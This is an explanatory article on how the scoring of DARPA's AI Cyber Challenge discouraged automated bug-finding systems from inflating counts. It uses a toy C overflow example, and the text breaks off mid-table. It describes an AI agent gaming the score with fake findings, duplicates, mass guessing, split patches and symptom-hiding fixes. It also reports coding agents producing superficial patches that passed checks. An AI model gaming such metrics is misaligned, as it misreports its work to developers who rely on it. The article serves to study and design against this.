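# The scoring rules of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and how they discouraged inflated counts

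## The competition, its score, and the ways a count can be inflated

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition for programs that find and repair security flaws in other software. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. Each team built one program, which the rules call a cyber reasoning system (CRS), and could not intervene while it ran.

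The systems searched open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. When DARPA (2023) announced the competition, it argued that such code runs in systems ranging from finance to power grids, that volunteers write much of it, and that defenders lacked tools to secure it at scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided their technology to the teams, and the Open Source Security Foundation advised on the challenges. AIxCC used real projects and its entrants had large language models, whereas an earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, had used simplified programs on an artificial platform.

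The prizes came to $29.5 million. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) offered $1 million to each of up to seven small businesses and $2 million to each of up to seven semifinal winners. The final added $8.5 million for the top three. This much money gave teams a reason to look for loopholes in the scoring. DARPA had thought about this early, and the same announcement, made four months after the launch, included a multiplier to penalise systems for "spamming guesses".

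Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024. AIxCC's results page lists the five projects their systems searched: the Linux kernel, Jenkins, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. The organisers had planted flaws in all five, and DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 of these flaws and patched 15. The systems also found one bug in SQLite3 that nobody had planted.

Seven teams went on to the final, which had different scoring rules. After three unscored rehearsals, the scored round opened on 26 June 2025. It lasted about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study written jointly with the organisers. The systems worked through 48 scored challenges, each consisting of a version of a real project and a deadline. The code came from 24 projects, ranging from 16,000 lines to 4.9 million for the largest, the network analyser Wireshark. Each team had $85,000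 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities and did not disclose how many each challenge contained. At least eight challenges contained none, so a system built on the assumption that there was always something to report could make serious errors. Real flaws already in the software also counted if a system could demonstrate them.

DARPA first gave the number of planted vulnerabilities as 70, but an editor's note in its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrected it to 63. The systems had found 54 of them, so the correction raised their success rate from 77% to 86%.

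### A flaw, a crash and a fix

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit. This invented example in C reads a name from a message whose first byte gives the name's length.

```c
void read_name(const uint8_t *msg, size_t size) {
    char name[16];
    if (size < 1) return;          // ignore empty messages
    size_t len = msg[0];           // first byte: length of the name
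    if (size < 1 + len) return;    // the message must be long enough
    memcpy(name, msg + 1, len);    // flaw: len may be more than 16
    show_name(name, len);
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_name(data, size);         // the harness
    return 0;
}
```

The program sets aside 16 bytes for the name and never checks that the name fits. If a message gives the name's length as 20 letters and includes all 20, the program writes the last four into memory that belongs to something else. An attacker who chooses those bytes well may be able to take control of the program.

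The second function is a harness, a small program that feeds supplied bytes into the software under test. The harnesses came with the challenges, so every system and the organisers could run an input in the same way. The overflow might otherwise pass unnoticed, because a C program can keep running for some time with damaged memory. A sanitizer, which is a checker built into the program, stops the program at the moment of the error and reports what went wrong. That stop is a crash, and the 21-byte message that reliably causes it is a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

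A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working. Here, adding the single line `if (len > sizeof name) return;` before the copy would be enough.

The last term is the SARIF report, a warning in a standard file format from a tool that reads code without running it. Such a report might correctly flag the `memcpy` line as a buffer overflow, or wrongly flag the read of `msg[0]` as unsafe for empty messages, which the line above already handles. The systems received reports of both kinds from the organisers during the final and had to determine which were correct.

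### Five ways to inflate a count

Suppose a company sets an AI agent to search its code and pays a fixed sum for every vulnerability the agent reports. The company wants safer software and uses the number of reports as a proxy for it. Count gaming means raising a reported number without a matching rise in the outcome it stands for. The few lines of C above allow at least five ways to do this.

The easiest way to inflate a count is to report flaws that do not exist. The false warning about `msg[0]` sounds plausible, and somebody has to read the code to reject it. In the final, such a claim earned no points as a discovery, because a discovery needed a PoV that crashed the software again when the organisers ran it.

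Requiring proof doesn't stop a system from reporting the same vulnerability many times, though. Every input length from 17 to 255 overflows the buffer, so one missing check yields 239 valid proofs even without varying the letters. To remove duplicates in the final, the organisers grouped the inputs that triggered the same underlying vulnerability and gave each system credit for only one. A system can inflate its count without any intention to cheat. The central machine of one finalist, Lacrosse, ran out of memory, and Zhang and colleagues report that the system's only output after that was more than 1,200 PoVs for a single planted vulnerability. With a fixed score per report, Lacrosse would have received credit for every one of them.

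Mass guessing can also inflate a score, even when a checker catches every wrong answer, if wrong answers carry no penalty. An agent with no understanding of the code could submit a hundred slightly different patches and let the checker pick out one that works. It could also guess at random whether a SARIF report is true and be right about half the time. The final's rulebook, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), calls these "brute-force or oracle approaches" and counters them with the accuracy multiplier, a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the share of wrong submissions grows. Guesses that are never submitted don't lower the multiplier. Fuzzing, the standard method of running a harness on huge numbers of altered inputs, is mostly guesswork, but a system does it on its own machines and need only submit the inputs that cause a crash.

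An agent could also inflate its count of fixes by splitting one repair into two patches, one that rejects names of 17 to 100 bytes and another that rejects names of 101 to 255 bytes. In the final, a patch had to stop every collected PoV for a vulnerability, including those from other teams, so each of these patches would fail once the collection included inputs from both ranges. If a system submitted two complete patches for the same flaw, a selection procedure scored one and counted the other as inaccurate.

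A patch can also hide the symptom and leave the flaw in place. Adding `if (len == 20) return;` blocks only the 21-byte message above, so another team's PoV of a different length would expose the flaw. Deleting everything inside `read_name` stops every crash, but a test with an ordinary five-letter name would show that the function no longer reads names. DARPA had conduct rules and audits for tricks that might pass the tests. The guide's example is a program that releases the same piece of memory twice, "fixed" by deleting every instruction that releases memory.

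Some of these patches look plausible. When Zhang and colleagues later ran two coding agents on the vulnerabilities from the final, the agents often capped the number of repetitions in an endless loop without correcting the mistake that made it endless. Some incorrect patches passed every automatic check, and human reviewers had to catch them.

### What the final paid for

The final's score put a price on four kinds of submission: PoVs, patches, SARIF assessments and bundles. A bundle is a claim that two or three other items, such as a PoV and a patch, concern the same vulnerability. For each challenge the organisers added up the points and applied the accuracy multiplier to the sum:

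challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (discovery + repair + SARIF assessment + bundles)

A team's score was the sum of its challenge scores. Because the multiplier applied to everything inside the bracket, a wrong patch could reduce the points a system had earned for correct PoVs in the same challenge, but it did not affect the score for any other challenge.

| Correct submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline |
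|---|---:|---:|
| PoV | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| SARIF assessment | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle | up to 7 | up to 5 |

A bundle earned half the combined value of its PoV and patch, up to 4 points, plus 3 points for linking both to the right SARIF report, for a maximum of 7. A wrong bundle subtracted points.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers set these weights by how much of a developer's time a submission saves, or wastes if it is wrong. A patch fixes the problem, while a PoV only shows that it exists. A correct bundle saves the developer from having to sort out which findings belong together, while an incorrect one misleads the developer about this.

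The weights alone made it hard to win just by finding many vulnerabilities. A system that only found a vulnerability earned at most 2 points. One that also patched it and bundled the two could earn 2 + 6 + 4 = 12. If the organisers had also sent out a true SARIF report about the flaw, the maximum was 2 + 6 + 1 + 7 = 16. The first design, from December 2023, had a different emphasis. It included a multiplier for finding many different classes of vulnerability and did not mention bundles or SARIF assessments.

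The fall from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one comes from the time multiplier, which applied to PoVs, patches and SARIF assessments:

time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)

The time multiplier started at 1 and fell linearly to 0.5 at the deadline. For a SARIF assessment, time was counted from when the organisers sent out the report. Bundles had no time multiplier of their own, but most still lost points for lateness because their scores were based on half the value of a PoV or patch, which was worth less if submitted late.

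According to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the window was 12 hours for a full-scan challenge, where a flaw could be anywhere in the code, and 6 hours for a delta-scan challenge, where the system looked for flaws that a specific change had introduced or exposed.

If `read_name` were a six-hour challenge, a system that submitted its PoV after one hour would have a multiplier of 0.5 + 5/12, or about 0.92, and score 1.83 points. A patch submitted after two hours, at a multiplier of 0.83, would score 5. The bundle would add half the sum of those scores, 3.42, for a total of 10.25 out of a possible 12. Submitting everything at the last minute would score 6.

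DARPA rewarded speed because attackers can use a flaw until it is patched. In presenting the final's scoring, DARPA (2025) described its goal as a future in which software vulnerabilities "are patched nearly as quickly as they're found". Rewarding speed can encourage teams to submit patches without checking them, but teams lost few points by taking time to check. An hour's delay took half a point off a patch in a six-hour challenge and a quarter of a point in a twelve-hour one, while an inaccurate patch earned nothing and could lower the score for everything else in its challenge. One finalist, Shellphish, had its system hold patches back for at least an hour so that it could find a smaller set that covered all the known crashes.

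## Proof of vulnerability: what had to be shown before a finding counted

The proof of vulnerability (PoV) rule was the competition's main safeguard against invented findings. DARPA simplified it between the semifinal and the final, so this section starts with the later version.

### From submission to verdict

Suppose a system in the final had found the overflow in `read_name`. Its submission would have looked roughly like this (the harness name is invented):

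```
challenge:     identifier sent with the task
harness:       name_fuzzer
sanitizer:     address
engine:        libfuzzer
architecture:  x86_64
input:         14 41 41 41 ... 41   (21 bytes)
```

The system had to name the harness because a challenge could have dozens. The challenge based on systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, had 47. The organisers used the sanitizer line to determine which version of the program to build, since each sanitizer detects different errors. The engine, which runs the harness, and the processor architecture each had only one permitted value. The input is the message in hexadecimal, which encodes the number 20 followed by the letter A 20 times. The submission had no field for describing the flaw or arguing that it was serious, so a system could not earn points with persuasive wording.

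DARPA evaluated submissions in stages. The server immediately rejected incomplete or late submissions. It ran the input from each remaining submission through the named harness, and the competing system could then look up whether the crash had appeared. After the round, the organisers could review the result again, by hand if necessary.

A proof of vulnerability (PoV) could score if it reliably reproduced its crash, and counted as inaccurate if it did not. Badly formatted submissions, server faults, and extra PoVs for a vulnerability the system had already proved were neutral.

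Crashes in the harness itself also neither earned nor lost points. If the harness for `read_name` first copied its data into a 100-byte buffer of its own, a 200-byte input would crash it before `read_name` ran. Users of the software never run the harness, so finding such a crash doesn't make them safer. Because these crashes earned no points, systems had no incentive to look for more of them. The lack of a penalty protected systems that had tested their inputs and seen a real, repeatable crash.

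In delta-scan challenges, an old flaw in untouched code counted only if the change being examined had exposed it, for example by turning on a setting that brought the faulty code into use.

### Naming the sanitizer and the commit

DARPA had originally planned to require more. Its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), the December draft of the rules, proposed that every PoV come with a "proof of understanding". The system would name the harness and sanitizer it expected to catch the flaw, and list the lines of code responsible. The lines would not affect the score, but a PoV would earn points only if it triggered the sanitizer the system had named.

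The security company Trail of Bits, whose system later finished second in the final, objected in January 2024. MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses has separate entries for out-of-bounds writes, out-of-bounds reads and out-of-bounds operations in general. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* pointed out that all three could describe a single flaw. In the `read_name` overflow, for example, `memcpy` writes past the end of the buffer, and `show_name` may then read past it. If each entry had its own sanitizer and the organisers accepted only one answer, they would reject working PoVs because competitors had chosen a nearly equivalent entry. The company asked for broader categories.

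DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) still required a matching sanitizer, but it replaced the lines of code with the commit (a recorded set of changes to a program) that had introduced the flaw. The organisers rebuilt each project's history to make clear which commit had introduced each flaw. They started with one large commit and then added smaller ones, some harmless and none with more than one planted flaw.

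| | Draft, December 2023 | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, June–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input that triggers the flaw | Required | Required | Required |
| Named sanitizer | Had to match the one that fired | Had to match the one that fired | Only selected the build |
| Source of the flaw | Lines of code, unscored | Commit that introduced it | Not required |
| Crash without a sanitizer | Did not count | Did not count | Counted |

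The extra evidence made it harder to score with a crash that the system had found by chance and could not explain. It also meant that a system could lose points on a true finding if it had a working input but misidentified where the flaw came from. In the final, DARPA accepted a reproducible crash as enough for a discovery and rewarded understanding of the flaw separately, through bundles.

Trail of Bits also worried that a system might reproduce a flaw from its training data instead of finding it, since language models have probably been trained on text about many published vulnerabilities. No version of the rule could prevent this, because a PoV looks the same either way. The company recommended that DARPA avoid older, published flaws. The organisers partly followed this advice. They based fewer than a third of the semifinal's planted flaws on existing ones, and for the final they wrote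 most of the flaws by hand, using old ones as inspiration.

### Running the test before submitting

The proof-of-vulnerability (PoV) rule moves the work of checking a report from the developer to the system, which can run the input itself and discard it if nothing happens. DARPA's *challenge 001 exemplar*, a Linux kernel practice challenge for the semifinal, came with scripts for building and running the software, although the organisers kept their own sanitizers private. In the final, teams had the same tools the organisers used for the official run.

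Penalising a wrong proof of vulnerability (PoV) made sense because the system could usually have prevented it by running a single command. It could not avoid a wrong assessment of a SARIF report in the same way.

Checks on the real flaws after the final suggest that the test worked. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit organisation, hired the security firm Ada Logics to verify them before anyone contacted the developers. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, OSTIF's account of the project, reports that the engineers received 27 candidate issues and eventually reproduced all of them. (Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct vulnerabilities.) The findings may have had other problems, but the systems had not made them up.

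A system's own test helps only if it matches the official one, and in two challenges many systems' tests did not. In the systemd challenge, the organisers planted a flaw that made the program release the same piece of memory twice. *Littoral Bonsai*, DARPA's archive page for that challenge, explains that systemd's functions for releasing memory are supposed to clear the variable that pointed to it. The planted version left the old value in place, so later code released the memory again.

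According to Zhang and colleagues, the crash appeared only when the same input ran a second time. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, so they would have seen it. Systems that ran the input only once detected no crash, discarded valid PoVs and lost the points, even though the organisers considered all four flaws in the challenge trivial to find by fuzzing.

The other case was dav1d, a video decoder. DARPA's *CVE 2024 1580* explains that the organisers used the code from just before the fix for a bug that Google's Project Zero had published, to see whether the systems could find it too. The bug is an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the variable that should hold it. AddressSanitizer, which detects invalid memory accesses, does not report the overflow, but UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does because it looks for operations whose result C leaves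 undefined.

Only Trail of Bits' system handled the dav1d bug successfully. Trying another sanitizer on dav1d would have taken little time, since Zhang and colleagues measured a build time of 38 seconds. Wireshark would have required more time and disk space, because one build took about eight minutes on a 128-core machine and produced more than 20 gigabytes of harnesses.

Both mismatches made systems miss real flaws rather than report false ones. False reports were also possible, because whether an input exceeds a time limit depends partly on the speed of the machine. A system running on an overloaded server might record a timeout that the organisers could not reproduce.

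### What counts as a vulnerability

For the final, DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash". After the round, the organisers pooled all the teams' proofs of vulnerability with their own and used these, rather than a fixed list, to determine which vulnerabilities each challenge had contained. A flaw that nobody could trigger therefore did not count in the scoring.

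"Crash" covers more than failures that occur in normal use. DARPA's *Arch Assembly Full* describes a challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. One real flaw, which the organisers had noticed in the existing code, was in a tool that extracts files from a document under whatever names the document gives them. A malicious name can place a file outside the intended folder. The program would normally keep running, but a sanitizer can stop it at that moment, turning the flaw into a crash.

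Flaws that no sanitizer recognises fall outside the definition. For example, a hospital's software might show one patient's records to another without any technical error. Developers would consider this a serious vulnerability, but a system that found it in the final could not have proved it.

The definition also leaves out whatever the harnesses do not reach, and a single line in a harness can hide a bug, as happened with dav1d. Galloway (2024), the Google security engineer who found the bug, noticed that the project's own harness rejected any frame with more pixels than a 4096-by-4096 square. Many users of dav1d had no such limit. Removing the line and running the multithreaded version of the harness with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer triggered the overflow. If the AIxCC organisers had supplied a harness with a limit that blocked the overflow, the same dangerous bug would have earned no points.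 The organisers also gave the systems five unscored challenges with no harnesses.

But the definition also lets in crashes of modest importance. Under Zhang and colleagues' classification, at least ten of the 23 planted Java flaws made the program run for too long or use too much memory. The POI challenge also had two planted crashes, both named "Crashy McCrashFace", that occurred when a sheet in a spreadsheet had a particular name. Curl's lead developer writes in *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) that the organisers added support for a made-up protocol, "totallyfineprotocl", to his data-transfer program and put a "rather crude" null-pointer error in it. Such an error usually just stops the program. Each of these flaws was worth the same 2 points as an overflow that might let an attacker take control of a computer.

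The real flaws were, if anything, less dangerous on average than the planted ones. At least ten of the 15 that the systems found in Java projects consisted of the program running out of memory or nesting its function calls too deeply. Woeste reports that some of the 27 issues did not qualify as security problems. POI's developers, for instance, warn users to expect any type of exception when processing documents, so they do not treat an exception as a vulnerability.

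The main argument for this definition is that a computer can apply it. The 2023 draft listed automated evaluation as an objective. Scoring only dangerous flaws would have required experts to decide how an attacker could use each crash, and teams would have had reason to dispute those decisions.

It is also hard to separate bugs from vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* adapts a remark about magic by the magician Teller to describe a vulnerability as sometimes just a bug that somebody has spent more time on than anyone would expect. A patient attacker may find a use for a crash that looks harmless today. Even a plain crash can matter if one malicious file stops a service that many people depend on.

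How hard a flaw is to prove has little to do with how much harm it can cause. No system could prove two of the null-pointer errors in curl, because the input had to pass through encryption or other transformations before it reached the faulty code. Systems gained nothing by looking for the most dangerous flaws first. If a system could produce memory-exhaustion crashes most easily, the discovery score gave it a reason to produce as many distinct ones as possible. These flaws would all be real, but the count would rise faster than the software's safety improved.

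For a competition, the trade-off was reasonable because the organisers chose the harnesses, wrote most of the flaws and could decide which crashes to accept. The POI page lists timeouts as enabled, while the label "NO_OOM" on the dav1d harness presumably means that running out of memory did not count there. The organisers had much less control over what real flaws the systems would find, as the triage results show. Woeste suggests that systems check a project's documentation before reporting a finding, to learn what its developers accept as a security bug. That would be a useful filter in addition to the crash test, but it relies on judgement, which the crash test was designed to avoid.

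### An undisclosed number of flaws

DARPA kept the number of vulnerabilities in each challenge secret in both the semifinal and the final, and the 2023 draft also ruled out feedback on how many were left to find.

The organizers withheld the number of flaws in each challenge. With that number, a system that had proved two of three flaws would have had more reason to submit a speculative patch, and it could have stopped searching once it found the last flaw. If the number was zero, it could have ignored every warning about the code and spent its budget elsewhere. Withholding the number also made the task more realistic, since developers don't know how many flaws their software contains either.

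The secrecy mattered less for PoVs than for the other submissions, because knowing that a flaw exists is not enough to produce an input that crashes the program. The main effect of the secrecy on discovery was that each system had to decide for itself when further searching was no longer worthwhile.

The organisers could not have given an exact number of flaws, because real flaws counted as well as planted ones. They planted none in the challenges based on healthcare-data-harmonization, a tool for converting medical data, and HertzBeat, a monitoring system, but competitors proved a real flaw in each. Other challenges may have contained nothing to find. One, described in DARPA's *Popular Cucumber*, consisted of the changes between two releases of the image library libavif. It had no planted flaws, and no team scored any points on it.

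A system designed to consider the size of a change could have guessed whether the organisers had planted a flaw in it. Zhang and colleagues report that the changes with planted flaws ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without any ranged from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. The organisers could have prevented such guessing by hiding some of their flaws inside full-sized updates like the one to libavif.

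## Counting each vulnerability and each fix once

A PoV shows that a flaw exists, but many PoVs can trigger the same flaw. For example, all 239 input lengths that overflow `read_name` pass the crash test. To give a system credit for only one of them, the organisers had to work out which crashes had the same cause.

### Grouping inputs by cause

Comparing crash reports to find duplicates can count one flaw twice or merge two flaws into one. A report usually gives the type of error and a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed. Suppose the program calls `read_name` both when a user logs in and when a user edits a profile. Two inputs can overflow the same buffer because of the same missing check but produce different traces, so a strict comparison would count two flaws. Comparing only the function where the program crashed would avoid that mistake, but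 it could merge separate flaws. If two functions each omit a length check before calling a shared copying function, the program crashes in the shared function both times, and the two flaws would be counted as one.

The organisers could run a second test because they had their own patches for the flaws they planted. They could add the missing check to `read_name`, rerun every input and see which ones no longer crashed the program. Those inputs all relied on the missing check, however different their traces were. The competing systems could not run this test because they did not have the organisers' patches. DARPA combined the two tests with other methods and shared the full procedure with the teams in advance.

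DARPA called the inputs in one group variant PoVs. Each group counted as one vulnerability, so a system did not need to report which flaw an input triggered or whether it had already proved that flaw.

Counting had been simpler in the semifinal, where the organisers planted at most one flaw in each commit, so two correct submissions that named the same commit had to concern the same planted flaw. This method only works if someone arranges the project's history this way. In ordinary software, one commit can introduce several flaws, and two commits that are harmless on their own can create a flaw together.

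The final's groups applied only within a single challenge, but other rules normally kept a system from scoring repeatedly for one old flaw when several challenges used the same project. No project had more than one full-scan challenge, and the delta-scan challenges counted only flaws that their own changes had introduced or exposed. Of the seven Wireshark challenges that Zhang and colleagues list, an old flaw could score in the full-scan challenge but normally not in the six delta-scan ones.

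### Ten inputs, four vulnerabilities

DARPA's guide for the final includes an example in which four systems, A to D, submit seven PoVs for one challenge and the challenge's authors add three of their own (labelled CA). The ten inputs fall into four groups:

| Vulnerability | Variant PoVs | Systems that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-1, B-1, B-2, D-1, CA-1 | A, B, D |
| 2 | A-2, CA-2 | A |
| 3 | D-2, CA-3 | D |
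| 4 | C-1 | C |

The seven submitted inputs earn six credits, two each for A and D and one each for B and C. System B submitted two inputs for vulnerability 1 but gets credit for only one. Teams do not split the points for a vulnerability, so A's credit for vulnerability 1 is worth the same whether or not B and D also find it.

The authors have no input for vulnerability 4, so it is presumably a real flaw they did not know about. If C had missed it, the challenge would officially have had three vulnerabilities. The groups also determine how hard each flaw is to patch. A patch for vulnerability 1 must stop all five inputs, including the one that earned B nothing, while a patch for vulnerability 4 only has to stop C-1.

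Only the later of B's two inputs scores. This can lower B's score, because a PoV is worth less the later it is submitted. If B submitted the first input one hour into a six-hour challenge and the second at the five-hour mark, its score for the vulnerability would fall from 1.83 to 1.17.

Scoring the last submission makes sense for patches, since a system may improve a patch during the challenge. It makes less sense for PoVs, because a second working input for the same flaw is rarely better than the first. DARPA wanted extra inputs for testing patches, but this rule slightly lowered a system's score for supplying them. Scoring the first PoV in each group would have removed that penalty without letting a system score twice for the same flaw.

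### How duplicates became neutral

DARPA changed its mind about duplicates twice in the details and once in substance:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final guide, March 2025 | Final guide, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV that scores | First | Last | Last |
| Other PoVs for the same flaw | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Neutral |
| Repeat patch for the same flaw | Inaccurate | Inaccurate if it fixes nothing new | Inaccurate if not selected |

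In the semifinal, DARPA's scoring server notified a system when its find was a duplicate. This helped the system sort its findings, but a system could also use the server to check whether two crashes had the same cause. Duplicates counted as inaccurate, so each such check risked lowering the system's accuracy.

The first version of the final guide kept the penalty for duplicates, but systems would no longer have learned about them during the round. DARPA would have identified duplicates afterward, scored the latest one and counted all the earlier ones as inaccurate. If a system submitted a second input for the same flaw, its correct first submission would have counted as inaccurate. DARPA would also have tested patches against only the scoring PoV from each team. In the example above, B-1 would have lowered B's accuracy, and no patch would have had to stop it.

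The June version, published 20 days before the scored round, made duplicates neutral and added every valid input to the tests. It refers to "previous rulings" on the subject, so the teams had probably heard about the change earlier. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reason for the change was that a varied collection of inputs helps developers check that a patch is complete.

Another good argument for the change is that a system could not predict exactly how the organisers would group its inputs, because their method relied partly on patches it had no access to. Penalising duplicates would have encouraged teams to build systems that held back any crash resembling an earlier one, including some caused by different flaws.

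Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single planted vulnerability. Without grouping, these would have earned three times the winning team's total score of 392.8, even at 1 point each, the value at the deadline. Lacrosse's actual discovery score for the entire final was 1.5 points.

The March rules would have been much harsher. With over a thousand inaccurate submissions, Lacrosse's accuracy multiplier for that challenge would have dropped almost to zero, and it would have lost nearly all the points it had earned there. That seems excessive for a malfunction, although a developer who received 1,200 reports of one bug would probably care little about the cause. Under the June rules, the inputs that reproduced the crash became tests for every team's patch, though they may not have been very useful, since inputs from one system for one flaw can be nearly identical.

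### Counting each class of weakness once

Grouping does not stop a system from collecting many separate flaws of whatever kind it finds easiest. In the semifinal, DARPA discouraged this with a diversity multiplier, which depended on how many classes of weakness a system had found and patched. It used the classes in MITRE's catalogue:

diversity multiplier = 1 + [log(1 + classes found) + log(1 + classes patched)] ÷ [2 × log(1 + all classes)]

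One example of a class was enough for full credit toward the multiplier. A system that found ten buffer overflows of the same class got the same multiplier as a system that found one, but it still received points for the other nine.

DARPA illustrated the formula with a competition of seven classes. Finding one of them adds 0.17 to the multiplier, finding three adds 0.33, and finding all seven adds 0.5. Patching adds the same amounts again, so a system that found and patched every class would double its score. The first class adds as much as the next two combined, or the last four combined. This rewards a system for covering a few classes quickly and gives it less reason to pursue the last one.

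The semifinal formula also took a logarithm of the discovery total, but not of the patch total, so twice as many discoveries earned less than twice the points.

The final had neither feature, and every distinct vulnerability had the same basic value. The organisers still varied the challenges, and Zhang and colleagues count 34 classes among the 63 planted flaws. But a diversity multiplier would have given teams less reason to collect one memory-exhaustion crash after another.

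It would also have created a counting problem, because the classes overlap. One flaw planted in commons-compress, a Java library for archive files, let a file name point outside the intended folder. Zhang and colleagues list it under three classes, all forms of that error. A scorer who counted every label would credit a system with three classes for finding one flaw, so somebody would have to choose a single label for each flaw.

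### Which patches scored

Patches are harder to count than PoVs because one patch can fix several vulnerabilities. In the final, a scoring patch earned up to 6 points no matter how many vulnerabilities it fixed. The organisers tested each patch on its own, then chose which of the working patches would score. The rest earned nothing and counted as inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues describe the selection as the smallest set of patches that together fix every vulnerability the system fixed, with a preference for narrower patches when several fix the same vulnerability. DARPA's guide puts narrowness before the size of the set. The order matters if a system submits one patch for each of two vulnerabilities and a third patch that fixes both. The smallest set is the third patch alone, worth 6 points, but putting narrowness first selects the other two, worth 12 points in total.

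The table follows the guide's order because the guide was the official rulebook. Flaw 1 is the overflow in `read_name`, and flaw 2 is an unrelated flaw elsewhere in the program. The points are for immediate submission, without the accuracy multiplier.

| Patches submitted | Points | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One complete patch for flaw 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Two complete patches for flaw 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
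| Two half-patches for flaw 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One patch for each flaw | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| One patch that fixes both flaws | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| One patch for each flaw, plus one that fixes both | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Repeating a fix adds an inaccurate submission and no points. Splitting a fix is worse. The two half-patches from the first section each reject only some of the overlong names, so both fail if the group includes inputs of all lengths. DARPA also stated that the number of scoring patches could not exceed the number of vulnerabilities that the system had fixed.

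In the March version of the guide, a patch was a duplicate if it fixed only vulnerabilities that the system's earlier scoring patches had already fixed. The order of submission could therefore change the score. A system that submitted the patch for both flaws first would get 6 points, and its two narrower patches would add nothing. If it submitted the narrower ones first, it would get 12. A system also could not replace a working patch with a better one, because the replacement would be a duplicate. Under the June rules, all the patches were considered together, and the latest was chosen between otherwise equal ones. A system could then improve a patch, though doing so left it with one inaccurate submission.

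### One flaw or five

The rules work well when everyone agrees on what a single vulnerability is. This was less clear in the challenge based on shadowsocks-libev, a program that relays encrypted internet traffic. The organisers planted five overflows in one long function that reads JSON data and counted them as five vulnerabilities, although all five repeat the same mistake and their crash reports differ only in the line number.

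According to Zhang and colleagues, the challenge was meant to test patching and the handling of duplicates more than discovery. Filters that compared crashes by function or by general similarity treated the five flaws as one. Systems had little reason to withhold possible duplicates here, because submitting a doubtful PoV could lower a system's score by at most 1 point through the time multiplier, and by much less if it followed soon after the first. If the flaw turned out to be distinct, the PoV earned at least 1 point.

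Three systems patched overflows in shadowsocks for which they had no PoV. They fixed all the instances together, as a careful developer would, but the scoring did not reward this. A system that submitted five PoVs immediately and fixed everything in one patch could earn 20 points: 10 for discovery, 6 for the patch and 4 for a single bundle, since each patch could count in only one. Five separate patches, each adding the check in one place, would earn 10 points for discovery, 30 for repair and 20 for bundles, or 60 in total.

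So splitting a fix did raise a team's score when the organisers had counted the flaws separately. DARPA's preference for narrow patches is sensible because developers can review and reject them one at a time. But when the same mistake appears in five places, most developers would probably rather review one patch than five.

PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, posed the opposite problem. The organisers planted six flaws that a single harness could reach. Four made the program run too long and two used too much memory. A timeout stops the program wherever it is when time runs out, rather than at the faulty line as an overflow does, so two runs of the same endless loop can give different stack traces. Zhang and colleagues found these crashes hard to tell apart.

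The flaws also hid one another. Once a fuzzer had found an easy timeout, it kept hitting that timeout and did not reach the flaws behind it. To count the others, a system would have had to patch the first flaw in its own copy of the program and search again, which would also have shown whether the remaining timeouts had a different cause. No team's system tried this, and the systems found few of the flaws in that harness.

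The organisers' patches could separate the PDFBox timeouts for scoring, but they do not establish how many vulnerabilities to count in the shadowsocks case. There, the count depends on how broadly somebody writes the fix. Five patches that each add one check produce five groups of inputs, while one patch that adds all five checks produces a single group. Grouping by crash location has the errors described earlier, and grouping by class would merge unrelated flaws of the same type.

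Probably no rule can avoid some arbitrary counts, because "one mistake" has no exact meaning in a program. Grouping by fix at least counts repair work, which matters to developers. For preventing inflated counts, it is more important that the competitors did not choose the unit. Lacrosse could not turn one vulnerability into 1,200, and the choice between counting one overflow or five in shadowsocks applied to every team. That choice did affect the published totals and the size of the prize for teams that handled the challenge well. If the organisers had counted the five overflows as one, the number of planted vulnerabilities would have been 59 instead of 63.

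The organizers had less information about real flaws, because they could not have prepared patches for flaws they did not know about. Zhang and colleagues list three integer overflows in shadowsocks as separate real vulnerabilities, and nine real vulnerabilities in PDFBox. At least four of those nine are stack overflows, in which nested function calls use up the memory reserved for them. Such a crash is also hard to trace to its cause, because the program stops at whichever call uses the last of the space.

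## Working patches: how a fix was checked

The organisers also tested patches against the groups of variant PoVs. Of the 12 points for proving, patching and bundling a flaw, 10 required a patch that passed every check.

### The four checks

A patch submission consisted of the challenge's identifier and a diff, a standard format in which a plus sign marks each line to add and a minus sign each line to remove. For the overflow in `read_name`, the diff would contain something like this:

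```diff
     if (size < 1 + len) return;
+    if (len > sizeof name) return;
     memcpy(name, msg + 1, len);
```

The system did not have to identify the flaw that the patch was meant to fix. DARPA ran three checks during the round and a fourth after the deadline:

| Check | When | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|
| The patch applies to the code | During the round | Inaccurate |
| The software and harness still build | During the round | Inaccurate |
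| The functional tests pass | During the round | Neutral |
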